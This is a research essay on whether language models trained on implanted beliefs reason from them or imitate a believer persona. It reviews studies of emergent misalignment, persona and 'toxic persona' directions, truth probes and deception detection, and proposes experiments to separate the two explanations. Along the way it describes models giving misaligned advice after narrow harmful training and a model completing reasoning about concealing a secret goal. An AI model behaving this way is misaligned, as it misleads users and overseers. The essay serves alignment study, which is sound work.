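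It is also unclear whether a model in this state is lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. It has probably just learned a response to the name, with no plan to mislead Alice. The models trained on false outcomes may likewise have only learned to produce certain sentences. But that alone would not explain why they also gave misaligned answers on other subjects.

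The two sets of answers differed in wording as well as in how believable they were, and a simple classifier that counted words could tell them apart. The researchers didn't test synthetic document fine-tuning. Documents about determinism might cause little misalignment, since they normally describe a world where determinism is true, but nobody has checked this.

### What truth probes may track instead of belief

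Much of this evidence depends on truth probes, which there is some reason to trust. *Social Priors* used a probe trained on the original Qwen3-32B, with simple statements about cities and Spanish translations, and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. Given one true and one false statement, the probe typically scored the true one higher about 96% of the time. It also responded correctly to negation. In all 12 testable cases, adding "not" lowered the scores of claims that a model had learned to accept and raised the scores of claims that it had learned to reject.

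The negation test shows that the probe responds to more than familiar words. The test can't rule out that the model is voicing a persona, because a character who accepts a claim also rejects its negation.

A truth probe might instead track agreement with the training data. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most of their training examples. It also discusses earlier work that linked truthful answers to writing styles, such as an encyclopedia's formal prose. According to the paper, models also develop a representation of truth that does not depend on style, but only after more training.

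Researchers usually train truth probes on facts that nearly all texts agree about, such as which country a city is in, so a probe may track agreement rather than truth. Such a probe would have little to detect for determinism, because philosophers disagree about it. If the score rises after the model is trained on documents that take determinism for granted, that might only mean that the model now predicts that people will agree with determinism.

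Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, raise a more serious problem. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, then replayed conversations in which the model appeared to claim that it was conscious or to teach the spiritual power of chakras. On questions about these topics, the separation reversed, and false answers now fell on the side where right answers had been. The separation changed little for basic science questions.

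In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representations flipped back and forth as the model took each side. A lasting change of belief could not explain this. Lampinen and colleagues attribute it to role-play, which suggests that the direction tracks what counts as true for the current speaker.

This conflicts with the finding that playing Darwin leaves truth representations almost unchanged, perhaps because the model treats obvious pretence differently. Lampinen and colleagues saw much weaker effects after science fiction stories than after conversations in which the model seemed to be speaking for itself. A prompt to play Darwin may work more like a story. But the staged argument between two copies was also a kind of pretence, and the two projects used different models and questions.

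A prompt may also temporarily change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues point out that a model whose statements differ between contexts may be lying in one of them, or it may be honest in both because its belief changed. If a probe's output reverses along with the model's answers, the model may temporarily hold the new belief or may only be voicing it for a character.

The choice of scale also affects the results. For the character-trained models, the gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods at layer 56 was 0.20 with a newly trained probe, 0.04 with the original model's probe and scale, and 0.39 with the original direction and a recalibrated scale. The gap had the same sign each time, but its size varied too much to support a precise ranking of how deeply different models believe something.

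A reliable difference between how a model represents implanted claims and ordinary facts would not prove that the model disbelieves the claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched its activations for a direction that would identify the false ones. They found one that worked for most claims, but not for the most plausible. One component of this direction responded to how normal a text was. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the direction may reflect the documents' style.

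Similar doubts apply to probes for dishonesty. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that hidden persona states carry behaviour from one situation to another, and that probes aimed at those states may therefore work in more situations. If this is right, a probe could help predict behaviour precisely because it detects the persona.

### More than one scale from role-play to belief

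*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* places its methods on a spectrum from role-play to belief, with persona fine-tuning near role-play, character training in the middle, and emergent misalignment near belief. The spectrum is a useful summary of the truth probe results, but other measurements give a different order. Character-trained models defended their claims slightly more often than misaligned ones, although their truth representations appear to have changed less. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a system prompt made models act on a claim about as readily as documents did, but the prompted models gave up the claim much more easily.

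These results came from different claims and models, so those differences could explain part of the disagreement. For example, the misaligned models had to defend claims about atrocities and capital cities, while the character-trained ones had to defend outdated science. If the results still disagreed with the same claims and models, that would suggest that belief depth involves several quantities.

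How widely a claim spreads across speakers is separate from how firmly any one of them holds it. A model could hold a belief firmly as the Assistant and drop it in every other role, or hold it weakly in every role. Qwen3's supposed errors mostly stayed with Qwen3, but in Wu and colleagues' experiments, training on Sam's thoughts changed the models' view of themselves almost as much as their view of Sam.

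Suppose the model recommends eighteen months for the burglar as the Assistant but goes back to three years whenever a prompt gives it another name. Determinism would then look like one character's opinion, even if the Assistant defended it well. If the model recommended eighteen months under every name, it would more likely be treating determinism as true in general. It could still have learned its leniency from the people who write about determinism, since a change in persona can also affect what a model represents as true.

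## Can the two be told apart inside the network?

Even if a model trained on determinism recommends eighteen months for the burglar under every name, its answers don't show how it reached them. Researchers can learn more by changing one candidate cause at a time in the model's internal activity and seeing which answers change. They have done this for personas and trained facts, but mostly in separate experiments.

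### Finding a persona direction

One way to find a persona direction is to give a model the same words twice and change only the description of the speaker. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had a model write answers under a neutral prompt and then read each answer back twice. One reading followed a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other a description of the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the words were identical, any difference in activity should reflect the speaker and not the content of the answer. In its simplest form, the direction is:

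v = average activity with the reckless speaker − average activity with the cautious speaker

Once v has been scaled to length 1, researchers can change the model's activity h in two ways:

- Adding the direction: h + c·v
- Removing the direction: h − (h · v)v

Here c is the strength of the addition, and h · v measures how much of the direction v the activity h already contains. If h · v is 3, adding v at strength 2 raises it to 5, and removing v sets it to 0. Several directions together form a subspace, which researchers can add or remove in the same way.

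A direction can cause recklessness if adding it makes a model reckless. If removing it prevents recklessness, the model was relying on it, at least under those conditions. Both tests need a comparison with random directions, since any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

The best-known version of the method is the persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, a model answers questions under two opposite prompts, such as an evil one and a harmless one. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait, and the researchers subtract the first model's average activity on one set of answers from its average on the other. In this version, the two sets differ in their words as well as their speaker. An evil answer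 to a question about a lost wallet might advise keeping the cash, so the vector may capture that advice as well as the evil persona.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for such vectors in saved versions of the model OLMo-3-7B. They could extract the vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from early versions still changed the finished assistant's behaviour. This fits the persona selection model, which traces personas to pre-training.

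Personas account for only part of a model's activity, however. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found the main directions along which the roles differed. On ordinary chatbot replies, these directions explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activity. The researchers think much of the rest reflects the content and grammar of the reply, so facts and reasoning could account for a large share of it.

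### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Researchers can also start from a trained model and ask what changed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this with versions of GPT-4o that they had trained to give incorrect advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their procedure had four steps:

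1. They measured how much each of 2.1 million features increased after training, and kept 1,000 candidates.
2. They added each candidate to the original GPT-4o and looked for misaligned answers.
3. They subtracted the most effective features from the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment shrank.
4. They read the texts on which each remaining feature was most active and gave it a name.

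The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was the direction that Marks and colleagues cite as active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. It also gave an early warning, since it was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment.

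The other features had different effects. Adding the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Different training data also raised different combinations of features. The misaligned models therefore don't all share a single villainous persona, which may help explain why some of them describe themselves as aligned and others don't. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from OpenAI, reports that other features, associated with a helpful assistant, suppress the misalignment.

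### Removing a persona throughout training

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after harmful training, so the training might have given those features their role. Nadaf avoided this problem by using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to fix the persona subspace beforehand. The subspaces for four domains, including code and sports, overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

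Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful training, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Harmful training, persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Harmful training, random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No harmful training, persona subspace added | up to 45.4% |

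The last figure rose steadily with the strength of the added vector, and adding a random vector produced no misalignment. This is strong evidence that a change of persona alone can make a model's answers worse on many topics.

Nadaf's experiment is weaker evidence that the persona subspace carries only a persona, because removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's capacity to represent any bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, 64% of the misalignment remained. The model may by then have had other ways to express it, or the later removal may have been a weaker intervention.

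Nadaf's measurements all come from one 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment by removing a persona direction throughout training, in models of two other sizes. But when they pushed a model away from the direction instead of removing it, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Nadaf also reports that when Chen and colleagues penalised a trait's direction during training, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. So if blocking a persona direction left a determinist model's taste for science fiction intact, the persona could still have produced that taste through other directions.

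Nadaf argues for an "inference account" of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice infers that a reckless person wrote it and then speaks as that person on every topic. The name can mislead, because this is the persona route as defined here. Nadaf's results therefore do not show that models work out what a belief implies. Under the rival "accumulation account", misalignment spreads because the changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too.

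One test compared these accounts by training models on the same insecure code, presented either as ordinary help or as teaching material. The first training step pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when the code was presented as ordinary help, as expected if the model was judging the intent of the code's author. But harmless chat pushed the model further still, and after 375 steps the models trained on ordinary help were no more misaligned than those trained on teaching material. The model's view of the author therefore seems to matter, but it explains only a small part of training's initial effect.

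### One added vector can encode a speaker or a fact

In their work on hidden cities and functions, Wang, Engels and colleagues reproduced much of out-of-context reasoning by adding a single vector to a model's activations. Reasoning from trained facts may therefore need no more machinery than a persona does. Such a vector could support either reasoning from a belief or adopting a believer persona.

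A vector that acts the same way on every text looks like a change of speaker. For example, the words closest to the vector of the model that had learned to choose safe options included "cautious", "lowering" and similar words in several languages, so the vector seems to represent a trait.

For the cities and functions, however, the researchers added the vector only at the codename, such as "City 12345", and left the rest of the text alone, including anything that might indicate who was speaking. A vector placed on a city's name can lead the model to treat that city as Tokyo, but it is hard to see how it could change who is speaking. Here the vector encodes a fact, and the model uses what it already knows about Tokyo to answer further questions. The position where a vector acts is therefore more informative than the fact that one vector is enough.

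A vector's direction is less informative. If a codename stands for London, the obvious vector to add is the activity on "London" minus the activity on the codename. The trained vectors that worked best bore little resemblance to such differences, and repeating the training from another random starting point produced quite different vectors. Vectors that point in different directions can therefore have the same effect, so a difference in direction between a "belief" vector and a "persona" vector does not show that they do different things.

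A constant vector might also encode only a topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after they learned false facts. The difference in activity revealed the topic of the training, even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. When the researchers amplified this difference in a model trained on false baking advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a method for baking cakes.

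They attribute this mainly to overfitting, since a model can do better on thousands of documents about cakes by always predicting cakes. Adding ordinary text to the training data greatly reduced the effect, though in one small model it also weakened the false belief. If researchers trained a model only on documents about determinism, they could easily mistake a general tendency to talk about free will for the belief itself or for a determinist persona.

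Even a vector that represents determinism could affect other answers in more than one way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) contrasts two explanations of how models use facts learned in training. Models may combine the facts in steps, or related material may become active together. Combining facts takes an extra computational step but allows a model to reason about counterfactual cases. A determinism vector could feed into an argument about what burglars deserve, or it could make everything that usually accompanies determinism more likely. To find out which, researchers would have to trace what happens after the model adds the vector.

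### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment can be explained without an evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, they measured how closely the original model's activity on each of 822 test questions resembled its activity on the training data. The closer the resemblance, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after training. The average correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before training.

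The form of the data also affected misalignment, which fell by an average of 52.5% when the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content. A theory on which the model only infers the author's character would not obviously predict this drop, because the rewritten data contained the same bad advice or odd preferences.

Misalignment directions also did not transfer between some datasets. Li and colleagues trained one copy of the model Olmo on bad medical advice and another on insecure code. The medical copy gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from it reduced this rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code copy instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

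This limits what one can conclude from Nadaf's finding that three misaligned models had changed in nearly the same direction. All three had learned to give bad advice, about medicine, finance or sport. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for bad medical and financial advice, but almost no similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code.

To test the persona explanation more directly, Li and colleagues told four models to act evil and compared them with models trained on insecure code. The trained models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.75. For the models that were only told to be evil, the average was −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

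That conclusion is too strong. The average for the prompted models hides large differences, and in Olmo the correlation was almost the same after an evil prompt (−0.66) as after training (−0.65). A persona that a model adopts on request may also differ from one that it learns. The results count against an evil persona that is equally present in every conversation, but a learned persona could produce the same pattern if it appeared more often in conversations that resemble its training data.

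Similarity to the training data also doesn't fully explain how harmful an answer is. Adding one or two random word fragments to the end of a question could greatly change the answer's harmfulness, and distance from the training data did not predict these changes.

When a belief has been implanted through training, similarity to the training documents could explain changes in a model's other views as well as reasoning or a persona could. Writing about free will discusses courts more often than science fiction. A model trained to believe in determinism might therefore change its answers about sentencing more than its taste in novels because questions about sentencing are closer to its training documents. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare views the belief implies with views associated with people who hold it, choosing ones that are equally close to the training data.

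### What a double dissociation would show

Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations, in which one injury impairs a first ability but not a second, and another injury does the reverse. For an implanted belief, one intervention should abolish the associated views and spare the implied ones, and another should do the opposite. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| View the model expresses | Before training | After training | Persona blocked | Inference blocked |
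|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied only | 30% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Associated only | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |

Both halves of this pattern are needed to show that the mechanisms are distinct. If a single quantity underlies both kinds of view, reducing it can lower the associated views much more than the implied ones. An intervention that only weakened the effects of training could therefore look as if it had removed a persona and left the reasoning intact. It could not also produce the opposite result, because reducing a single quantity lowers both kinds of view.

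A bridge premise, such as the claim that a choice is not free if earlier causes determine it, would be a better target to block than the belief in determinism. Without that belief, the model would have no reason to draw conclusions from determinism or to speak as a determinist, so both kinds of view might disappear. With only the bridge premise blocked, the model should still assert determinism, and perhaps still express a liking for science fiction, but stop drawing conclusions about what people deserve.

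There could be two mechanisms even if experiments find no double dissociation. In a cascade, the persona supplies premises for the reasoning, so blocking the persona would also remove some implied views. The intervention might also be too crude, as Nadaf's may have been when it removed the narrow behaviour along with the broad misalignment.

No known published study shows a double dissociation between the implied and associated views of an implanted belief. Work on features in GPT-4o comes fairly close, since different features produce different kinds of bad behaviour, but most of them seem to represent a character or a tone. Wu and colleagues weakened one trained belief about the self by removing a component specific to it, while removing another belief's component had little effect, but they did not compare implied with associated views.

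*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a related result for beliefs described in the prompt. A model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue and, when asked what Anna thinks, answers "blue". When the researchers copied in a small part of the model's activity from a similar example about something red, the answer became "red". The same part also controlled answers about the cup's real colour. The two kinds of answer differed in routing, the process that determines whether the model draws on Anna's belief or on reality.

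If trained beliefs work in a similar way, a model could separate facts from speakers' opinions by routing them differently rather than storing them in different places, and a search for separate stores could miss this. However, the examples all followed a few simple templates, and nobody has shown that a belief like determinism, learned from thousands of documents, works the same way.

### How a label can assume the answer

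To run such a test, researchers need one direction for "persona" and another for "belief", but the usual methods label directions before anyone knows what they do. If researchers look for a persona direction by comparing a model's activity when the prompt describes the speaker as a determinist and as a believer in free will, the difference will include determinism itself. Removing that direction might stop the model from reasoning about desert, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the reasoning depended on a persona.

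They could instead describe the typical holder without mentioning the belief, for example as a secular academic with a dry style and a taste for hard science fiction. The resulting direction would be a better candidate for a persona, though it might still include determinism if the model strongly associates the belief with that kind of person.

Researchers often choose features by their descriptions as well. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) starts with the 200 features that increase most for each topic. The researchers then hand-pick those whose descriptions mention things like uncensored personas, manipulative language or a mocking tone. This is a reasonable way to find features that affect misalignment, but it can't show that personas explain misalignment better than other features do, because the selection favours personas. Moskvoretskii and colleagues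 note that the field has no precise definition of "persona" and uses the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". Without a precise definition, a general tendency to give harmful advice could count as a persona.

A direction that reliably detects something does not necessarily control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a 2026 paper, one direction perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. Adding it should have made the model decline more questions about invented things, but the model declined fewer and made up more answers.

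A failed intervention can be just as misleading. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tried to control which of several "mental spaces" a model drew its answer from. A hand-built direction changed the answer 48% of the time, within the 16–58% range for random directions. A subspace of at most four dimensions, trained to change the answer, gave full control. If the researchers had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the model had no mechanism for selecting a mental space.

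Another risk is that a subspace trained to produce the desired effect may change the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use, if the training method is flexible enough. A label for a direction is more convincing if it predicts effects that were not used to find the direction. For instance, if researchers find a "persona" direction using taste in novels and tone, changing that direction should also change other associated views they listed in advance, but not conclusions that could be reached only by reasoning from determinism.

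## Experiments whose outcomes would separate the hypotheses

An experiment can separate the hypotheses only if they predict different answers to the same question, so researchers should write down the predictions before training the model. The five tests below compare four hypotheses: the model may reason from the belief (the inference route), imitate the belief's typical holder (the strong persona thesis), mix the two, or simulate a competent thinker who holds the belief (the weak persona thesis).

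### Five tests

Researchers could rule out imitation of existing believers by inventing a belief. They could write documents in which vorlite, a made-up mineral, feels pain when heated, then ask the model whether a factory should line its kettles with it. *ethics based refusals without ethics based refusal training* used answers in a believer's voice for its experiment with an invented religion. Here the documents would be impersonal, such as data sheets and tables of measurements, and would not mention anyone's opinions or what people should do with vorlite. Leaving out experts and institutions should do little to weaken the model's belief. When Slocum and colleagues varied how credible the people and institutions in their documents seemed, the models' beliefs hardly changed, and consistency between documents mattered more. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief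 somewhat, so the data sheets should stay technical.

Another test gives people who hold a belief a typical opinion that differs from what the belief implies. The documents treat determinism as true and supply the premises needed to argue from it to milder sentences. They also report, without explanation, that determinist judges pass unusually long sentences. A model that reasons from determinism should recommend a shorter sentence for a burglar, and a model that imitates determinists should recommend a longer one.

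Researchers can also keep the profile of the people who hold the belief the same and reverse a bridge premise. Suppose a lenient country halves the normal sentence if the offender did not choose freely, while a strict country increases it by half because it considers such offenders more dangerous. If the normal sentence is 36 months, a model that thinks determinism rules out free choice should recommend 18 months in the lenient country and 54 in the strict one. A copy of the model trained to believe in free will should recommend 36 months in both.

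If these laws are in the prompt, almost any persona could read and apply them, including a typical determinist. If they are in the training documents, the model has to combine facts that it learned separately, which it may be unable to do. In *Physics of Language Models*, some models answered at least 99% of one-step questions about birth years correctly but did little better than guess on two-step ones. If the model leaves the burglar's sentence unchanged, the cause might therefore be weak reasoning instead of a persona. Researchers should try both placements and add a neutral question of the same form, such as what a museum charges to store an object if copper objects cost extra and the documents say this one is copper. If the model fails the neutral question, its answer about the burglar is not evidence for a persona.

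Researchers can use the attribution test to find out whether a model has learned something about the world or about a speaker. They train one copy of the model on documents that present determinism as true, another on documents that say this assistant believes determinism, and a third on documents that say many people believe it. The third copy shows how much of any effect comes from repeating the claim. They then ask each copy about the burglar under several assigned names. The Qwen3 study covered only part of this design, because all its documents about false beliefs attributed them to Qwen3.

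In the remaining test, researchers would remove persona directions from the model's internal activity while it learns determinism, and measure implied and associated views separately. They should remove random directions from other copies for comparison. When Drake and Eberstadt removed a misaligned model's own persona direction after training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from about 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction, matched for its effect on coherence, left the rate near 22%. In Nadaf's experiment, the random subspace had as many dimensions as the persona subspace but may have carried less of the model's activity, so a better control would also match the amount of activity. Researchers should also check that, with the persona directions removed, the model can still learn a belief that has no typical holder, such as the one about baking cakes at 450°F.

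| Test | Inference route | Typical-holder persona | Blend | Competent-thinker persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented belief | Implied views appear | No definite prediction | Implied views appear | Implied views appear |
| Reversed stereotype | Shorter sentence | Longer sentence | In between, or some of each | Shorter sentence |
| Reversed premise | Answer reverses | Answer stays the same | Answer moves part of the way | Answer reverses |
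| Attribution | "Determinism is true" has the largest effect, under every name | "This assistant believes it" has the largest effect, mainly under the assistant's own name | Both have an effect | Implied views appear under any name whose bearer the model takes to believe determinism |
| Persona directions removed | Implied views remain | Implied and associated views both fade | Associated views fade and some implied views remain | Implied views remain, unless the directions also carry the thinker |

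The predictions for a blend are the least specific, because they depend on how much each mechanism contributes. Researchers can make the blend hypothesis easier to refute by estimating those contributions from one test and using them to predict the results of another.

### A worked example with harsh determinists

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers describe 60 burglaries to a model. In each case, the law fixes 18 months in prison to protect the public, and the court can add up to 36 months for what the burglar deserves. Because the fixed term already covers public protection, the model can't use public protection to justify a longer sentence. The original model adds 18 months on average, for a total of 36.

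The researchers then train copies of the model on documents that treat determinism as true. They vary two other things:

- **The bridge premises.** In some documents, people deserve punishment only for free choices, and a choice that earlier causes determine is not free. In others, such a choice can still be free and deserve punishment.
- **The holders' profile.** Survey tables show determinist judges adding either the full 36 months or nothing, with no reasons given.

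No document draws a conclusion about sentencing from determinism. The table shows the average sentence, in months, that each hypothesis predicts. A competent thinker who accepted the documents' bridge premises would give the same answers as the inference route.

| Do burglars deserve punishment, given the premises? | Determinist judges | Inference route | Typical-holder persona | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
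| No | Harsh | 18 | 54 | 36 |
| No | Lenient | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Yes | Harsh | 36 | 54 | 45 |
| Yes | Lenient | 36 | 18 | 27 |

The top row is the reversed stereotype. It would be hard to interpret alone, since an equal blend gives 36 months, the same as a model that has learned nothing. With all four rows, researchers can calculate two effects:

holder effect = average with harsh judges − average with lenient judges

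premise effect = average when burglars deserve punishment − average when they do not

If the model uses the inference route, the holder effect should be 0 months and the premise effect 18 months. If it adopts the typical-holder persona, the holder effect should be 36 months and the premise effect 0. An equal blend of the two should produce a holder effect of 18 months and a premise effect of 9.

A baseline group should train on the same amount of unrelated text. *Story Imprinting* shows why this matters. GPT-4.1 preferred charities that help future generations 16% of the time before training, and 72% of the time after training on stories in which characters from elite universities defended such priorities. But the figure was 69% when the researchers assigned the universities at random, so the characters' elite universities explain almost none of the increase.

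Reading about many long prison sentences might also make any model harsher. To measure this, the researchers train further copies on the same documents with "determinist judges" replaced by "judges who belong to astronomy clubs". If these copies also recommend longer sentences when the judges in their documents are harsh, that part of the holder effect doesn't depend on the judges being determinists. The comparison group should resemble the Assistant about as closely as determinists do, because *Story Imprinting* found that models adopt more from characters who resemble the Assistant.

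The sample size should count training runs as well as questions. All the answers from one run share whatever that run happened to learn, so asking about 6,000 burglaries instead of 60 would not make up for having too few runs. Suppose the average sentence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 months. With eight runs for each row of the table, the holder effect compares 16 runs with 16 others, and its standard error is:

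4 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 1.4 months

The astronomy-club version needs the same number of runs. The difference between the holder effect and the astronomy-club effect would have a standard error of √(1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2 months. If determinist judges really added 6 months beyond the effect of exposure, the experiment would have about an 84% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Including eight baseline runs, the researchers would train 72 models. This is many more than usual (*Story Imprinting* mostly used two or four runs per dataset), but feasible with small models.

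Suppose the averages for the four rows are 26, 16, 41 and 31 months. The holder effect is 33.5 − 23.5 = 10 months, and the premise effect is 36 − 21 = 15 months. If harsh astronomy-club judges raise sentences by 4 months compared with lenient ones, subtracting this leaves a holder effect of 6 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. The premise effect is five-sixths of what pure inference predicts, and the remaining holder effect is one-sixth of what pure imitation predicts. This would suggest that the model combines the two but relies mostly on inference.

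### John and Sam

Tim Hua's proposed experiment could help show how well a model needs to know a type of believer before it starts to imitate one. It uses two invented assistants, John and Sam. John likes the beach, football and Renaissance art, while Sam likes the beach, basketball and Dutch Golden Age art. Researchers would train a model on documents about both, then train it to like the beach and see whether it also comes to like football. They would vary how many documents describe each assistant and which one the model learns about first.

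In a version of the experiment about determinism, both characters would be determinists. John would favour short prison sentences and hard science fiction, and Sam would favour long prison sentences and opera. The model would then be trained on impersonal documents stating that determinism is true. If it imitates determinists in proportion to how often they appear in its training data, three times as many documents about John as about Sam should lead it to choose science fiction over opera about 75% of the time. If it reasons from determinism, that choice should not depend on the ratio, and the prison sentences it recommends should depend only on the bridge premises.

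Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but *Story Imprinting* tested parts of it separately. In one experiment, the model trained on 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. When someone told these characters not to do something, one type started talking about bees and the other about crows. *Story Imprinting* also swapped the habits, in case one was easier to learn. The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. A prompt that made the model dismissive reversed the pattern, so the model had learned both habits.

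Another experiment varied the number of stories about a helper who gives harmful advice after being insulted. When 100 of the 6,000 stories featured such a helper, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users, and the rate rose as the number of these stories increased.

Moral views can transfer in the same way. When characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, GPT-4.1 took that side in 55% of its answers to open-ended questions. The share was 21% when those characters argued for the opposite view and 28% when the universities were random.

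None of these experiments varied the number of documents about each of two characters who share a belief and then trained the model on that belief. But the results suggest that the number of documents alone would not predict which character the model imitates. If John resembled the Assistant more than Sam did, the model might imitate John more even if fewer documents were about him. Researchers could test this by swapping the two characters' tastes and opinions.

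### Results that leave the question open

Broad changes in a model's answers fit all four hypotheses, and may also just reflect how thoroughly the model learned its training data. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a line to other models and used it to predict how often a model would give unsafe answers on a new topic from how often it did so on the topic it was trained on. The prediction typically explained about two-thirds of the variation. Researchers comparing how far two beliefs spread should therefore choose versions of the models that assert the beliefs equally often.

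A model's description of itself is also weak evidence. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote the opening line of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which was about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the line with "making paperclips", a stock example of a dangerous goal in stories about AI takeover. Anthropic considers it extremely implausible that training gave the model this goal, and thinks it probably came from AI characters in the pre-training text. A model that calls itself a determinist may likewise be completing a familiar pattern.

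A higher score on a truth probe suggests at most that the model has come to represent determinism as true, which could happen through either mechanism. Other measures may also conflict with the probe. As Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on increasingly wrong answers, the probe became worse at distinguishing those answers from true ones, even though the models still favoured the true ones in multiple-choice questions.

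A fluent written argument for a shorter prison sentence doesn't distinguish the hypotheses either, because a model could imitate the many such arguments that determinists have published. The text also may not show how the model reached its answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) discusses evidence that a model's internal activity can indicate whether its answer will be correct before it has finished writing out its reasoning.

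### Confounds and controls

Instruction-following could explain some results of the attribution test. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* suggests using context distillation to check this. Researchers would record the model's answers to questions about itself under the prompt "You are Qwen3", train it on those answers and then test it without the prompt. If it still expressed Qwen3's supposed beliefs, instruction-following would be a less likely explanation.

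Stereotypes can affect a test even when the belief is new. A model might associate concern for vorlite with animal-rights campaigners, so researchers should also ask it about vegetarianism, which the belief has no bearing on. The language model that writes the documents can introduce stereotypes too, for example by portraying determinist judges as cold or bookish. In its university experiments, *Story Imprinting* avoided this by generating each story with a placeholder and adding the university's name afterwards. The same method would work for "determinist judges", but not for a trait such as sarcasm, which affects everything a character says.

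Researchers could avoid taking a side on what determinism implies by asking philosophers who have not seen the model's answers whether each view follows from determinism and a stated list of premises. Compatibilists could take part, since they would judge only whether the argument is valid, not whether its premises are true. Using invented sentencing laws would avoid much of the dispute because their consequences are easier to check.

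Training may also damage a model's reasoning but leave it able to repeat common opinions, which would make the inference route look weaker than it is. In the Qwen3 study, training on one new fact made the model more confident about other facts it had not yet learned, but no more accurate. A general knowledge test could fail to show that a model has become worse at combining premises, so researchers should ask neutral two-step questions before and after training.

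The model may also assert determinism while still representing it as false, and this mismatch may itself cause misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that misalignment rose as models kept more of their belief in the truth, and that it rose faster when the training answers were written under an instruction to assert a falsehood than when they were based on a coherent story. Researchers should therefore measure how strongly each model still rejects determinism and use the same style of document in every group.

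### Two hypotheses that predict the same answers

None of these tests can distinguish between a model that reasons competently from its own beliefs and one that simulates a competent thinker with exactly the same beliefs. The two would always give the same answers, so adding more questions would not help.

Mistakes don't distinguish the two mechanisms, because a simulated thinker could make any mistake that the model might make on its own. If the model draws a bad conclusion from determinism, for example, the network may have reasoned badly or simulated a thinker who did.

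Anthropic describes a similar case, in which one persona inside a model plays the Assistant as an actor would. An unfaithful actor might distort the part for its own purposes. A faithful one plays the Assistant as realistically as possible, so its presence doesn't change what the Assistant does as long as it stays in character.

The attribution test can show that a model can simulate someone who disagrees with it. For example, the model might defend determinism when it speaks as the assistant in the documents and reject it under every other name. But this would not show whether the model also simulates a thinker who agrees with it. To find a difference in the answers, researchers would have to give the simulated thinker a belief that the model lacks, but then they would no longer be comparing the original two hypotheses.
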